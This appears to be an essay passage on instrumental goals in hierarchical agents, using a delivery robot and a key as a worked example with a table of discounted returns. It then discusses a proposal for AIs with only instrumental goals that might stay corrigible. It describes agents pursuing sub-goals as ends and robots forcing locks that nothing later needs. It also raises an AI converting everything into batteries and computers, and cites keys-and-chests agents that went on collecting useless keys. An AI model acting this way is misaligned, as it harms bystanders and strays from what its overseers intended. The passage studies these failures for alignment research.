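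For example, suppose a delivery robot's worker can reach the key in four steps by driving fast, but this uses so much charge that the robot then has only a 50% chance of completing the delivery. Driving normally takes six steps and leaves enough charge. Once the robot has the key, the rest of the plan has a value of 0.81, as before, or half that, about 0.41, if the battery is low. The worker's return is the number it gets for its final state, discounted by 0.9 for each step.

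| What the worker's final number measures | Fast | Normal | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the key (1 in both cases) | 0.66 | 0.53 | Fast |
| Value of the rest of the plan, including the effect of the battery | 0.27 | 0.43 | Normal |
| Value of the rest of the plan, ignoring the battery | 0.53 | 0.43 | Fast |

The worker behaves as the argument predicts only in the middle row. For that, its reward has to reflect the value of the whole remaining plan, taking into account anything the worker might spoil. A worker with an ordinary pseudo-reward for the key pursues the key as an end, whatever the goal is called and even though the designer and the planner think of it as a means.

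The worker also has to find out when the key stops being useful. If the porter opens the door while the worker is on its way, the key loses its value, but a worker with outdated information will carry on. Giving every worker this much knowledge removes some of the benefit of a hierarchy, because each worker's learning problem is no longer small.

Even an agent with a perfect instrumental goal protects only what its final goal needs. A robot with a single parcel to deliver has a reason to force a lock if doing so saves a step, because it will not need the lock afterwards. A robot that will deliver to the same room for years has a reason to keep the lock working, along with anything else that future deliveries might require. But neither robot has a reason to avoid inconveniencing a stranger who has nothing to do with the deliveries.

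Supporters of the argument have a bolder proposal for this problem, which is to build an AI with only instrumental goals and no terminal goal. It would avoid interfering with the sub-goals that almost everyone has, such as having energy, money and accurate information, so it would rarely get in anyone's way. The supporters hope it would also be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down.

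Critics reply that the considerate behaviour in these examples comes from shared ends. Two robots that both want the post delivered will cooperate however we describe their goals, but this doesn't show that either would respect someone with different ends. One critic also worried that such an AI might turn everything into batteries, computers and robots, because they are useful for so many purposes. The answer was that it would build them only in ways that left other plans intact and made the results available to everyone. This depends on the AI knowing what other people's plans need, which is the worker's problem with the battery on a much larger scale.

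The proposal so far consists of arguments and suggestions for research. One suggestion is to train a system alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks and see whether it learns to leave things in good order for the others. The keys-and-chests agents are a reason to test this carefully, because they kept collecting keys after the keys had stopped being useful, even though the reward treated keys purely as a means. To check for the same failure in a system that has learned to be considerate, researchers would have to change the task so that its habits no longer help. For example, a robot that always returns the key to its hook should leave it with the porter on a day when the porter needs it.
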